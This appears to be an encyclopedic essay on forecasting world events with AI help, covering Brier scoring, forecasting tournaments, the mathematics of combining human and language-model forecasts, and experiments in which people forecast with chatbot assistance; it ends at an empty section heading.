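# AI-assisted forecasting and how well people anticipate world events

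## What a forecast is, and what it means to anticipate events

Forecasting world events means stating in advance how likely it is that a war will start, a government will fall or a price will pass some level. Diplomats, investors, intelligence analysts and journalists have long done this, mostly in words. In recent decades, researchers have asked forecasters for numerical probabilities and checked them against what happened. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now produce these probabilities too, and the best of them score close to the most accurate human forecasters. Measuring the accuracy of these forecasts only partly answers whether the tools make people better at anticipating major events.

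The claim that tension in the seas around China might turn deadly cannot be marked right or wrong. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that "might happen" can stand for a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, and that a forecaster can always say the event nearly happened or still will. In September 2011 a tournament for the US intelligence community asked whether a lethal confrontation involving government forces would take place in the South or East China Sea by 31 December 2011. That question names a place, defines "lethal" (at least one civilian death) and sets a deadline, so an official can later resolve it, which means settle it as yes or no under rules written in advance. The best forecasters began at roughly 20%, about the rate at which such events had occurred in earlier four-month periods, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed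 without one. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman caught fishing illegally by the South Korean coast guard stabbed one of its officers to death. The murder surprised everyone, according to *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014), and the forecasters' scores suffered.

### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome o, or (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and a forecast of 90% scores 0.01. If it does not happen, the 70% forecast scores 0.49 and the 90% forecast scores 0.81. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

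Tournaments average these scores over questions, and usually over every day that a question stays open. The papers from the 2011 tournament use Brier's original version, which adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no". This doubles the score on a yes/no question, so scores run from 0 to 2. On that scale, trained teams scored 1.44 on the China Seas question, about the score a constant forecast of 15% would have received. Untrained people working alone did slightly better, at 1.31.

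Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of an event is q and reports p. Her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term reflects her own uncertainty about the event, and her choice of p doesn't affect it. The first term is zero only when she reports what she believes. If she believes 70%, an honest report gives her an expected score of 0.21, and reporting either 90% or 50% worsens that to 0.25. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. The plain distance between forecast and outcome is not proper. Under that rule the same forecaster expects 0.42 if she says 70% and 0.30 if she says 100%, so she does better by exaggerating. Other proper rules differ mainly in how heavily they penalize extreme overconfidence, and Mellers and colleagues found the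 same main effects under the three most common ones. For very rare events, though, almost any low forecast earns a good Brier score, so the average barely separates skilled forecasters from lazy ones.

One question can't separate skill from luck, because events that a good forecaster gives a 20% chance should still happen a fifth of the time. Forecasts on many questions can show two kinds of skill, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. (Statisticians often call it "resolution", a word forecasters also use for settling a question.) The average Brier score equals calibration error, minus discrimination, plus a term for how much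 the outcomes vary.

Suppose three people forecast the same 100 questions, of which 40 turn out yes. Anna says 40% every time. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish one question from another, and her Brier score is 0.24 (lower is better). Ben gives 70% to 40 of the questions, of which 28 happen, and 20% to the other 60, of which 12 happen. He is also perfectly calibrated, and because he discriminates between more and less likely events, he scores 0.18. Carla sorts the questions exactly as Ben does but says 100% and 0%. She scores 0.24, the same as Anna, because her overconfidence cancels the benefit of her sorting. Real forecasters are overconfident in a milder way. In the 2011 tournament, the volunteers' calibration was good overall but worst when they were certain. Forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of the time a question was open were right only about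 70% of the time.

### From expert judgment to tournaments

Philip Tetlock, a political psychologist, was the first to test experts this way on a large scale. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists on matters such as the stability of multi-ethnic states and the risk of war between countries. The experts were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models. According to a review of Tetlock's later book, *Superforecasting*, about 15% of the events they gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of the events they considered sure things did not. Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the "foxes" among them, who drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily, beat the "hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to everything, on both calibration and discrimination.

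Tetlock's study measured how well experts ordinarily forecast, not how well they could if they tried hard, because he had promised them anonymity and staged no public competition. It therefore doesn't prove that experts can't forecast, though people often cite it as proof.

In 2011, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence community, began sponsoring the tournament that posed the China Seas question, to find the best achievable forecasting performance. Intelligence officials chose the questions, and five university groups recruited forecasters and submitted daily probabilities. The Good Judgment Project, a group of volunteers led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Project's yes/no questions alone drew 694,442 forecasts from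 9,480 people over four years. Tetlock and colleagues report that the Project's best combined forecast beat the simple average of an untrained control group by 60% and the other teams by 40%.

AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a more famous comparison, a claim that the Project outdid a prediction market inside the intelligence community by 25 or 30%. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so they can read the price as a probability. The traders in this one were professional analysts with classified information. Part of the Project's margin may come from its formula for combining forecasts rather than from its forecasters.

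The researchers assigned volunteers to different conditions at random, so they could measure what helped. Training took less than an hour. It taught people to start from how often events in a comparison class happen, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence and similar errors. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that the training improved Brier scores by 6 to 12%, depending on the year. They cite the American claim in 2003 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as an example of a neglected comparison class. About 26 of 194 countries, or 13%, held nuclear, chemical or biological weapons at the time. Iraq's history gave reasons for an estimate well above 13%, but they found no record that analysts had considered the figure.

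Teamwork helped more consistently than most theorists of crowds would have guessed. People who shared articles and argued on a team website forecast more accurately than people who saw only the crowd's numbers, who in turn did better than people working alone. Some theorists had argued that forecasters should work alone so that their errors would cancel. For its second year, the Project also took the top 2% of first-year performers, 60 people, called them superforecasters and put them in five teams of twelve. The table gives the average scores that Mellers and colleagues report for that year, on the 0–2 scale, where a constant forecast of 50% on yes/no questions earns 0.50.

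| Group | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the first week of a question, the superforecasters were already about as accurate as untrained individuals were in the last. The forecasters picked their own questions, so the groups are only roughly comparable. The superforecasters did not fall back towards the average in the second year, as they would have if their first-year results had been luck. The reasons for their accuracy are less clear. They had proven ability, but they also had strong colleagues and a flattering title, and they updated their forecasts far more often than anyone else, making 7.8 predictions per question against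 1.6 on ordinary teams. Tetlock and colleagues list how they would have done without the title as an open question.

### What an AI forecaster does

Older algorithms were of little use in geopolitical forecasting. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues explain in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2023) that an analyst who wants to predict the spillover from the Syrian civil war can't observe thousands of such wars, and so lacks the data to fit a powerful statistical model. A language model can work from text instead, although it also has only one Syrian civil war to learn from.

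An AI forecaster is a language model inside a program that turns a question into a probability without human help. It starts with the question, the deadline and the resolution rules, just as a human forecaster would. The model writes search queries, and a search engine returns news articles and data. The model then works through the material in writing, typically looking for a base rate and listing reasons for and against, and ends with a probability. Because a language model's output varies from one run to the next, the program repeats the process several times, sometimes with different models, and takes the mean or median of the results. This cancels much of the scatter between runs, but it can't remove an error that every run shares, such as one caused by a misleading article that every search turns up.

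People can use such a system in three ways. In AI assistance, a person consults the system and then makes her own forecast. For example, she might start at 15%, see that the system gives 35%, weigh its reasons and settle on 25%. A pooled forecast comes from a formula, such as the simple average of her 15% and the system's 35%, and she never needs to see the system's figure. In replacement, no person makes a forecast, and the decision-maker receives the system's 35%. The first two methods both produce 25% in this example, but only in AI assistance does the forecaster have a chance to change her mind.

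Real projects mix these arrangements. In a later IARPA programme that Mellers and colleagues describe, forecasters could work with statistical predictions of quantities such as the price of gasoline in Nairobi. A formula then combined the human and machine forecasts, weighting them partly by past accuracy. The combined forecasts were more accurate than those of human forecasters alone. We can't tell from this whether seeing the machine's predictions improved people's own forecasts or whether the gain came from the formula.

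### Accuracy and anticipation

Weather forecasters found long ago that a forecast can be accurate without being useful. In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. Consistency is how well it matches the forecaster's real judgment, which proper scoring encourages. Quality is how well forecasts match what happened. Value is how much they benefit people who use them to make decisions. Murphy also warned that value may not always increase with quality, at least when quality is reduced to a single measure.

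Anticipation is broader still. It is the ability to ask the right questions in time, hold accurate probabilities, understand what drives them, and use them in decisions. People who rely on a forecasting tool also need skills that they keep when they don't have it. Probabilities can become more accurate without improving any of these other abilities.

The China Seas question shows how much a forecaster's score can depend on a question's wording. Intelligence analysts worried about naval clashes in the region, among other scenarios, but the incident that resolved the question involved a fisherman with a shard of broken glass. Someone who had said 90% would have scored very well without knowing anything about the region's navies. The scores also can't show whether the volunteers would have noticed a danger that no one had thought to ask about, because intelligence officials selected the tournament's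 questions and the volunteers chose among them.

Every group in the table forecasts more accurately as the deadline approaches, partly because forecasters learn more and partly because less time remains for anything to happen. Questions in those two years stayed open for 102 days on average. Even an excellent forecast in the final week comes too late for a government that needs six months to build up grain stocks.

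It is harder to tell from a score whether a forecaster understands an event's causes. When Mellers and colleagues studied why training, teamwork and elite teams had improved forecasts, they were surprised to find that more than half of the gain came from reducing noise, the random scatter in people's forecasts. The rest came from reduced bias and better information. Chang and colleagues asked trained forecasters which principles lay behind their explanations. Those who cited comparison classes tended to score better, but the political principles as a group, such as knowing the powerful players and what they want, made no detectable difference. These self-reports prove little about what causes accuracy, but they suggest that a person can forecast an event well with a modest understanding of its causes. A minister who hopes to prevent the event needs to know why it would happen.

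To be useful, a forecast also has to reach someone making a decision and be able to change that decision. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) takes as its motto Murphy's remark that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value"; they gain value by influencing what people do. *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, a guide from the European weather centre ECMWF, gives the simplest model of how this works. If protection costs C and the unprotected loss is L, the user does best to protect whenever the probability exceeds C/L. If closing a port costs $1 million and a storm would do $10 million of damage to an open one, the threshold is 10%. A better forecast that raises the probability from 20% to 40% doesn't change the decision, while one that lowers it from 12% to 8% keeps the port open. In world politics, hardly anyone can state C and L so precisely, and the person with the probability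 often lacks the authority to act.

AI assistance most directly calls into question the requirement that people be able to forecast well without the tool. The benefit of the Project's short training module lasted through seasons of eight to ten months, although participants could return to the material whenever they liked. People who get probabilities from a system on demand may learn nothing lasting from it. Practice won't necessarily make up for that, since Chang and colleagues found that having taken part in an earlier year did not by itself significantly improve scores. To find out whether AI assistance teaches people anything, an experimenter has to take the system away and score them again.

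## When combining human and AI forecasts should help, in theory

Suppose a prediction market gives a 70% chance that the US Federal Reserve will cut interest rates at its next meeting, and a language model gives 55%. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) uses this example to argue that someone who already has the market's forecast should ask whether the model's forecast can improve it. Most people would instead ask which of the two has the better record, but a less accurate model may still draw on information that the traders have missed.

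Replacement advantage is the Brier score of the existing forecast minus that of the AI forecast, so it is positive when switching to the AI would help. Combination value is how much the existing forecast's Brier score falls when the AI forecast is mixed in at the best possible weight. A model can have combination value even if its replacement advantage is negative. Tiwari and colleagues use the term "relative competence" for what a model contributes given the forecast already available.

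### Finding the best weight

Call the existing forecast g, the AI forecast f and the outcome y, which is 1 or 0. A pooled forecast takes the form g + λ(f − g). A weight λ of 0 keeps the existing forecast, 1 replaces it with the AI's, and 0.5 averages the two. The pool's error is (g − y) + λ(f − g). Squaring this and averaging over questions (written E) gives its Brier score:

E[(g − y)²] + 2λ E[(f − g)(g − y)] + λ² E[(f − g)²]

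The first term is the Brier score of the existing forecast. The whole expression is a parabola in λ, and its lowest point lies at

λ = −E[(f − g)(g − y)] / E[(f − g)²]

At that weight, the pool improves on the existing forecast by

(E[(f − g)(g − y)])² / E[(f − g)²]

The top of the fraction multiplies the AI forecast's difference from the existing forecast, g, by the error in g. If g is too high, g − y is positive and a useful AI forecast lies below g, so the product is negative and the best weight is positive. If the differences are unrelated to the errors, the products average zero and so the best weight is zero, however often the AI forecast differs from g. If the AI forecast tends to differ in the wrong direction, the best weight is negative and the pool should move away from it.

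Four questions are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Outcome y | Existing forecast g | AI forecast f | g − y | f − g | Product | Best pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.04 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.12 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.12 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.33 |

The existing forecast has a Brier score of 0.10. The AI forecast scores worse, at 0.135, mostly because it missed badly on the last question. The products average −0.03 and the squared disagreements average 0.095, so the best weight on the AI forecast is 0.03/0.095, or about 0.32. Pooling at that weight lowers the Brier score by 0.0009/0.095, or about 0.0095, to about 0.0905. The AI forecast helps despite its worse score because it is right on the two questions where the existing forecast is least sure.

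The weight doesn't have to be exact. The score plotted against the weight is a symmetric parabola, so any weight between zero and twice the best one beats the existing forecast. Here a plain average scores 0.094, better than either forecaster alone. In general, a plain average beats the existing forecast only if the AI's best weight is above a quarter. Because nobody knows the outcomes in advance, the weight has to come from earlier questions, and far more than four of them.

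The same algebra shows how bad an AI forecaster can be and still help. The best weight on the AI's forecast is positive as long as the correlation between the two forecasters' errors (measured around zero, not around their means) is lower than the existing forecast's typical error divided by the AI's. If the AI's Brier score is 25% worse than the existing forecast's, the correlation has to be below about 0.89. Many mediocre forecasters would meet this condition, though the gain may be tiny.

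### A test on 4,974 questions

Tiwari and colleagues tested this on 4,974 yes/no questions that had already resolved. The existing forecasts came from the prediction markets Polymarket and Manifold, from forecasting crowds, and from standard statistical models for topics such as economic data and counts of armed conflict. Four language models forecast the same questions without seeing the existing forecasts. For each question, a program weighted the forecasts using only questions that had resolved earlier, and it fitted separate weights for each source that had enough history.

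The best of the four models scored 0.0946 alone, 24.94% worse than the existing forecasts' 0.0757. The researchers had first corrected the existing forecasts for past miscalibration, so that the models would get no credit for that correction. The pool scored 0.0732, an improvement of 3.35%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.80% to 4.90%. The absolute gain of 0.0025 is small, about what a forecaster gets from saying 70.4% instead of 70% about an event that happens.

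The test is probably weak evidence about the best current systems. It used small models from OpenAI's gpt-oss and Meta's Llama families without search, so anything they added came from general knowledge. The models also forecast questions that had already been resolved. The researchers used only questions dated at least 31 days after each model's assumed knowledge cutoff, but they acknowledge that the training data could still have included some outcomes. On 1,173 later questions that they had held out, the gain was similar, at 0.0023, but the confidence interval included zero.

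How much the models added depended on the forecast they were combined with. The gain was 0.0048 on questions from the crowd forecasting site INFER, 0.0037 on Manifold, and only 0.0004 on Polymarket, where the interval included zero. For market and crowd questions, the models' combined weight averaged 0.20 in the quarter of questions with the fewest participants and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. A large crowd may already have used most of the information in a model's forecast, although participation is only a rough guide to accuracy.

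Combining stronger AI systems with market prices has had mixed results. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that searches for news and combines ten runs per question. On a set of actively traded markets, it scored 0.126 against the market's 0.111 (lower is better), so it would have been a poor replacement for the market. Still, the best mix of the two gave the system about a third of the weight and scored 0.106 on questions not used to fit the weights. On market questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark, the system scored 0.075 against the market's 0.097. Adding the market price there made the system's forecasts slightly worse, so it was better to use the system alone.

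A later test found no gain from combining AI forecasts with market prices. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) gave four 2026 models search results collected while 144 questions on the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi were still open. The market's last prices before the events scored 0.176, and the models' average scored 0.219. A pool that gave the models half the weight scored 0.189, and one that gave them a fifth scored 0.179. A parabola drawn through these scores is lowest when the models' weight is near zero, slightly below zero for the last forecasts and slightly above zero for all forecasts taken together.

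The AIA system chose its own searches, while the ForecastGym models all read the same recorded search results. The AIA comparison was also retrospective, so any outcomes revealed by its searches would have inflated the weight given to its forecasts. ForecastGym avoids that problem, but it is small, and nearly three quarters of its questions concern sport and culture. In busy markets, it is sensible to give an AI forecast little weight until its own record justifies more.

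The human can also be the weaker forecaster. In a tournament on the prospects of new ventures, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found no gain from combining the best human evaluator with the best model, or from any other human–AI pair it examined. It scored forecasts by how well they ranked the ventures, so the Brier formula doesn't strictly apply, but the logic is similar. If people's judgments add nothing to the model's, averaging the two only weakens the model's forecast.

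### Why independence matters

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use an old identity from machine learning to show how disagreement affects a plain average of any number of forecasts. The squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the members minus their diversity. Diversity is the average squared distance between each member's forecast and the group's average forecast. In the four-question example, the two forecasters' scores average 0.1175 and their diversity is about 0.024, so the plain average scores 0.094. If all the members give the same forecast, their diversity is zero and averaging does not reduce the error.

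Language models from different companies often make similar forecasts. Aitchison and colleagues, at the forecasting company Mantic, compared five models on 113 questions from a 2025 tournament and looked for the best combination of five forecasts per question. The best combination used two forecasts from a model they had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 ranked only third on its own, but removing it lowered the combined score by 1.7 points on a scale where a constant 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1, because the two were nearly interchangeable. The researchers chose the combination on the same questions they scored it on and gave no confidence intervals, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

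In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) found something similar on a larger scale. They sorted 70 AI forecasters into 16 groups and tested whether two weaker members of a group could together match the strongest. In 11 groups, at least one pair did. But a user would still have to find such a pair in advance, and adding more models didn't consistently help.

Peng and colleagues also cite Jeddi and colleagues, who found that the more accurate a language model's forecasts are, the more they correlate with those of human crowds. Better models may therefore improve a crowd's forecasts less than their own scores suggest.

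Independence also affects how confident a combined forecast should be. Suppose two people begin at even odds and each arrives at 70%. If they read the same article, the right answer is still 70%. If they used separate evidence, their odds of 7 to 3 multiply to 49 to 9, or about 84%. A plain average gives 70% in both cases. Forecasters therefore often push an average away from 50%, which statisticians call extremizing. The correct amount depends on how much the members' information overlaps. *AIA Forecaster* raises the odds to the power √3, which turns 70% into 81%. This improved the score of its ten-run average from 0.114 to 0.108 on one benchmark. Ten runs of one system are hardly independent, so the correction probably works mainly because the system's averages are too cautious.

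### Showing one forecaster the other's number

Forecasters lose independence when they see each other's answers. People who see a number tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring, and language models do something similar. *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (2024) is an early study of this. In its first part, 12 language models forecast 31 yes/no questions from a three-month tournament with 925 human forecasters. The models' combined accuracy was not statistically distinguishable from the human crowd's, but with only 31 questions, the study could have missed a fairly large difference. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared a crowd of models with prices on Manifold over 208 questions. The models' Brier score (lower is better) was about twice as high as the market's, even when the prices came from the latest date in any model's training data.

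In the second part of the 2024 study, GPT-4 and Claude 2, both models from 2023, received the median human forecast, and their accuracy improved by 17 to 28%. Averaging the models' original forecasts with the human ones was even more accurate. A model given the human median also produces a kind of average, but nobody has checked its weighting against past results.

Tiwari and colleagues measured this loss on their 4,974 questions by running the models again and showing them the existing forecast. The models' own Brier score improved from 0.1017 to 0.0979. Their typical disagreement with the existing forecast fell from 12.6 percentage points to 7.2, and their combination value fell by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. The second version would therefore look better to anyone comparing the models by their own scores, though it was less useful to someone who already had the forecast. Newer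 models also move towards a number they see. In ForecastGym, Gemini 3.8 Flash's disagreement with the market fell by about half when it could see the price.

The loss may be greater when a whole crowd consults the same model. Suppose four people give an event chances of 35%, 55%, 75% and 95%, and it happens. Their individual scores average 0.173, but their average forecast of 65% scores 0.123. An AI forecast of 60% would score 0.16, which is better than the average individual score but worse than the crowd's. If all four people move halfway towards the AI forecast, their individual scores improve to an average of 0.153, but the score of their average forecast worsens to 0.141, so an organisation that relies on that average is worse off.

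By moving halfway towards the AI's forecast, the four forecasters have in effect given it a weight of 0.5 in the pool. That weight reflects how much they defer to the AI, regardless of its record. An organiser who collected their forecasts before they saw the AI's could still choose a better weight. The same problem can arise when several ministries consult the same model, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

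Forecasters can still benefit from working together, because sharing evidence can reduce their average error by more than it reduces their diversity. This may be why the Good Judgment Project's teams did well. An AI that supplies new evidence could have the same effect, while one that supplies only a number is more likely to make everyone's forecasts alike. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues have looked for such a loss of diversity in a trial of AI assistance.

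### The hybrid confirmation tree

Some organisations need a yes or a no instead of a probability. For them, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a person and a machine first decide independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. The machine's answer therefore stands unless two people reject it.

Suppose each person is right with probability h and the machine with probability m, and their errors are independent. The tree is then right with probability

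hm + h²(1 − m) + h(1 − h)m

The first term covers cases where the first person and the machine are both right. The other two cover cases where one of them is wrong and the second person chooses the right answer. If people are right 70% of the time and the machine 80%, the tree is right 82.6% of the time, which beats both the machine and a majority vote of three people (78.4%). It also uses only 1.38 people per decision on average, compared with 2.42 for a majority vote that stops as soon as two people agree.

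This advantage disappears once the machine is good enough. Two such people who agree are right about 84% of the time, by the same calculation as for the two 70% forecasts above, so letting them overrule the machine helps only if the machine is right less often. With a machine that is right 90% of the time, the tree is right only 86.8% of the time. Correlated errors among people reduce the benefit further, because two people who share a misconception will overrule a correct machine.

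Berger and colleagues applied the tree to six existing datasets on skin cancer, deepfake videos, criminal rearrest and geopolitical forecasting. On 52 forecasting questions from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, an IARPA programme, the tree was right about 10.4 percentage points more often than a three-person majority vote. On 422 questions from ForecastBench, the margin was 4.5 points. Across the six datasets, the tree needed 28 to 44% fewer human decisions than the majority vote, but the machine alone was more accurate than the tree in all six.

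The ForecastBench result is also a weaker test of independence than it appears. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, received "freeze values", which on market questions are the human crowd's forecasts from shortly before. It was compared with members of the public recruited online, so some of its lead over them may have come from the better-informed people behind those crowd forecasts.

Turning forecasts into yes or no also discards much of their useful information. Berger and colleagues counted any human forecast below 50% as a no, so 5% and 45% became the same answer. A port that should close at a 10% risk of a storm needs to tell them apart. An organisation can lower the machine's threshold to catch more such cases, but this also produces more false alarms. The machine's answers alone were more accurate than the tree's in all six datasets. Berger and colleagues defend the tree partly on grounds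 of accountability, since at least one person has endorsed every decision it produces.

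## Experiments that give people AI help

To test whether AI assistance improves people's forecasts, researchers give an AI system to some people and not others, then score everyone's forecasts. They can also score the AI alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) use "augmentation" for cases where people with AI beat people without it, and "synergy" for the higher standard of a person and an AI together beating either alone. If an organisation cares only about accuracy and could use the AI's forecast by itself, it needs synergy to justify adding a person. The best-known trial of AI help in forecasting can't establish augmentation or synergy.

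### Good advice and bad advice

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) recruited people from the online panel Prolific in November 2023 for *AI-Augmented Predictions* and asked them to forecast six numbers about five weeks ahead. They analysed the answers of 991 people. Participants earned $5, and three people drawn at random from the ten most accurate won $100 each. Everyone had to send a chatbot at least one message and could then use it as much as they liked.

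The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots. Two ran on GPT-4-Turbo, which OpenAI had released that month, and had no internet access. The researchers instructed one of these to act as a superforecaster by starting from base rates, weighing reasons for and against, and giving a number with a range. They instructed the other to neglect base rates and be overconfident. The control group got DaVinci-003, a much weaker OpenAI model, which was instructed not to forecast.

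Each person's error was the distance between their forecast and the true value. To make errors comparable across questions about things as different as flights and roubles, the researchers divided the errors on each question by their spread in the control group. The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the superforecasting assistant (24% lower) and 0.64 with the overconfident one (28% lower). The difference between the two assistants was not statistically significant. The table shows how far each assistant's own answer was from the truth when the researchers asked it directly, followed by the average errors of the three groups.

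| Question | Good adviser's own answer | Bad adviser's own answer | Control group's error | Error with good adviser | Error with bad adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | 6% too low | 13% too high | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 20% too high | 471% too high | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin's hash rate | 49% too low | 57% too high | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
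| Commercial flights in one day | 4% too low | 46% too high | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers posted in December | 55% too low | 322% too high | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Roubles per dollar | 15% too low | 70% too high | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

The Bitcoin question distorts the averages. It asked for the network's hash rate, a measure of its computing power that runs to hundreds of millions in the unit used. Many participants seem to have confused it with Bitcoin's price in dollars and gave answers that were far too small. People with the bad adviser made this mistake less often, and their median answer was about 100,000 times higher. Without that question, the good adviser reduced errors by 41% and the bad one by 29%, a statistically significant difference. The researchers excluded the question after seeing the data, and they say the result needs replication.

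Even then, the bad adviser helped. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model makes people think harder. A simpler explanation, also consistent with the scores, is that advice that is off by half usually still has the right number of digits. For example, few people know how many commercial flights operate in a day, and some control answers were so far off that they stretched the scale. The bad adviser's answer to that question was 46% too high, yet its users' average error was only 0.03.

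The researchers also scored each group's median answers, which extreme answers hardly affect. Without the Bitcoin question, these scores were 0.15 for the control group, 0.11 with the good adviser and 0.28 with the bad one. By this measure, bad advice did harm and good advice helped only a little. An analyst who follows migration for a living already knows roughly how many people cross the Mediterranean each month, so the headline gain of 24 to 28% is a poor guide to how much the same assistant would help her.

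Every group had AI, including the control group, which the researchers gave a chatbot so that it would engage with the questions as much as the others did. They acknowledge that their assistants could therefore have made people worse than they would have been alone, though they think this is unlikely. The assistants also differed in two ways, since the stronger models were allowed to forecast and the weaker one was not. Participants didn't give probabilities on the main questions, so the trial doesn't show whether AI help improves calibration.

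Three further tests were inconclusive. One compared how much AI helped more and less skilled forecasters. In studies of consultants, call-centre staff and programmers, AI has tended to help weaker performers most, but Schoenegger and colleagues found almost exactly the same benefit for both groups. However, their measure of skill was crude. It relied on guesses about other participants' answers and on three quick probability questions. One of these was whether an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more would happen anywhere in the world within five weeks, which is practically certain. The people classed as skilled were not significantly more accurate on the main questions, so a difference in benefit would have been hard to detect.

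The researchers also tested whether crowds do worse when everyone consults the same model. They compared the groups' median-based scores but did not measure diversity directly. The group with the bad adviser had the best score over all six questions but the worst when the Bitcoin question was left out. The test of whether AI helps more on hard questions also depends heavily on the Bitcoin question. Participants had rated Bitcoin and migration the two hardest questions, so leaving out Bitcoin leaves only one "hard" question.

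### AI help compared with other sources of information

In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (2024), Lippert, Dreber and colleagues compared a chatbot with ordinary internet search, since people who forecast without AI can still look things up. They brought 223 people, mostly students, into a laboratory at the University of Auckland in September and October 2023. Participants spent 25 minutes making forecasts unaided and another 25 revising them. During the revision, 116 people could use a chatbot running on GPT-4, and 107 could search the web but not use AI.

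The forecasters predicted the results of an experiment that had been run but not yet published. In it, people from 23 countries rated men and women who reacted to a workplace incident with or without anger. Each forecaster predicted how much anger would change ratings of six traits, such as competence and warmth, for each combination of the rated person's gender and the rater's, making 24 forecasts in all.

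The median forecaster's squared error fell from 0.27 to 0.23 with the chatbot, which was statistically significant, and from 0.30 to 0.28 with web search, which was not. But the two improvements did not differ significantly. The trial is good evidence that people revise their forecasts in the right direction after talking to GPT-4, but weak evidence that this helps more than spending the same time on Google.

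GPT-4 alone did much better than the people using it. Its median error over 50 runs was 0.09, about the same as the error of 119 researchers who had forecast the same results. The students with the chatbot closed less than a quarter of the gap between their first attempts and GPT-4's typical answer. Lippert and colleagues let the students use the chatbot however they liked and did not establish why the students gained so little.

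Before the students in the chatbot group used AI, their average forecasts had a correlation of 0.92 with the actual results, compared with 0.87 for the researchers' average. The students as a group knew which effects would be larger but misjudged their size. Using the chatbot made their forecasts of size more accurate and left the correlation at 0.92.

These results may not carry over to world events. Gender had little effect in the experiment, so the 24 outcomes mostly reflect differences among six traits. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, after the experiment but before its publication, and the researchers checked and found no sign that the results were in that data. The researchers knew the results when they wrote GPT-4's prompt, and they used a single prompt to limit any influence of that knowledge.

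IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition is closer to the subject, although it predates chatbots. A University of Southern California team joined in 2017 with a multimillion-dollar grant, according to USC Viterbi's *It's Not Magic, It's Science* (2020). The team built SAGE, a website that showed forecasters predictions from statistical models. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin and colleagues, 2023) reports on 1,085 users who forecast 398 questions over eight months. The whole system, which also combined human and machine forecasts by formula, was more accurate than a baseline that used only people.

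Some of that gain may have come from the formula, but Benjamin and colleagues also found that skilled forecasters who could see the machine forecasts did better than those who saw only historical data. This is some evidence that a machine forecast can help people who already have the relevant data, but it doesn't show that novices benefit in the same way. The machine forecasts came from methods such as ARIMA, which extends patterns in past values. Such methods suit questions about oil prices better than questions about whether a government will fall.

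Schoenegger and colleagues describe Human Forest, a different tool from that period, which let forecasters define their own class of similar events and look up its base rate in a historical database. Its users were more accurate than statistical models. They had to judge which events were comparable, a step people can skip when an adviser gives them a ready-made number.

### AI agents in group forecasts

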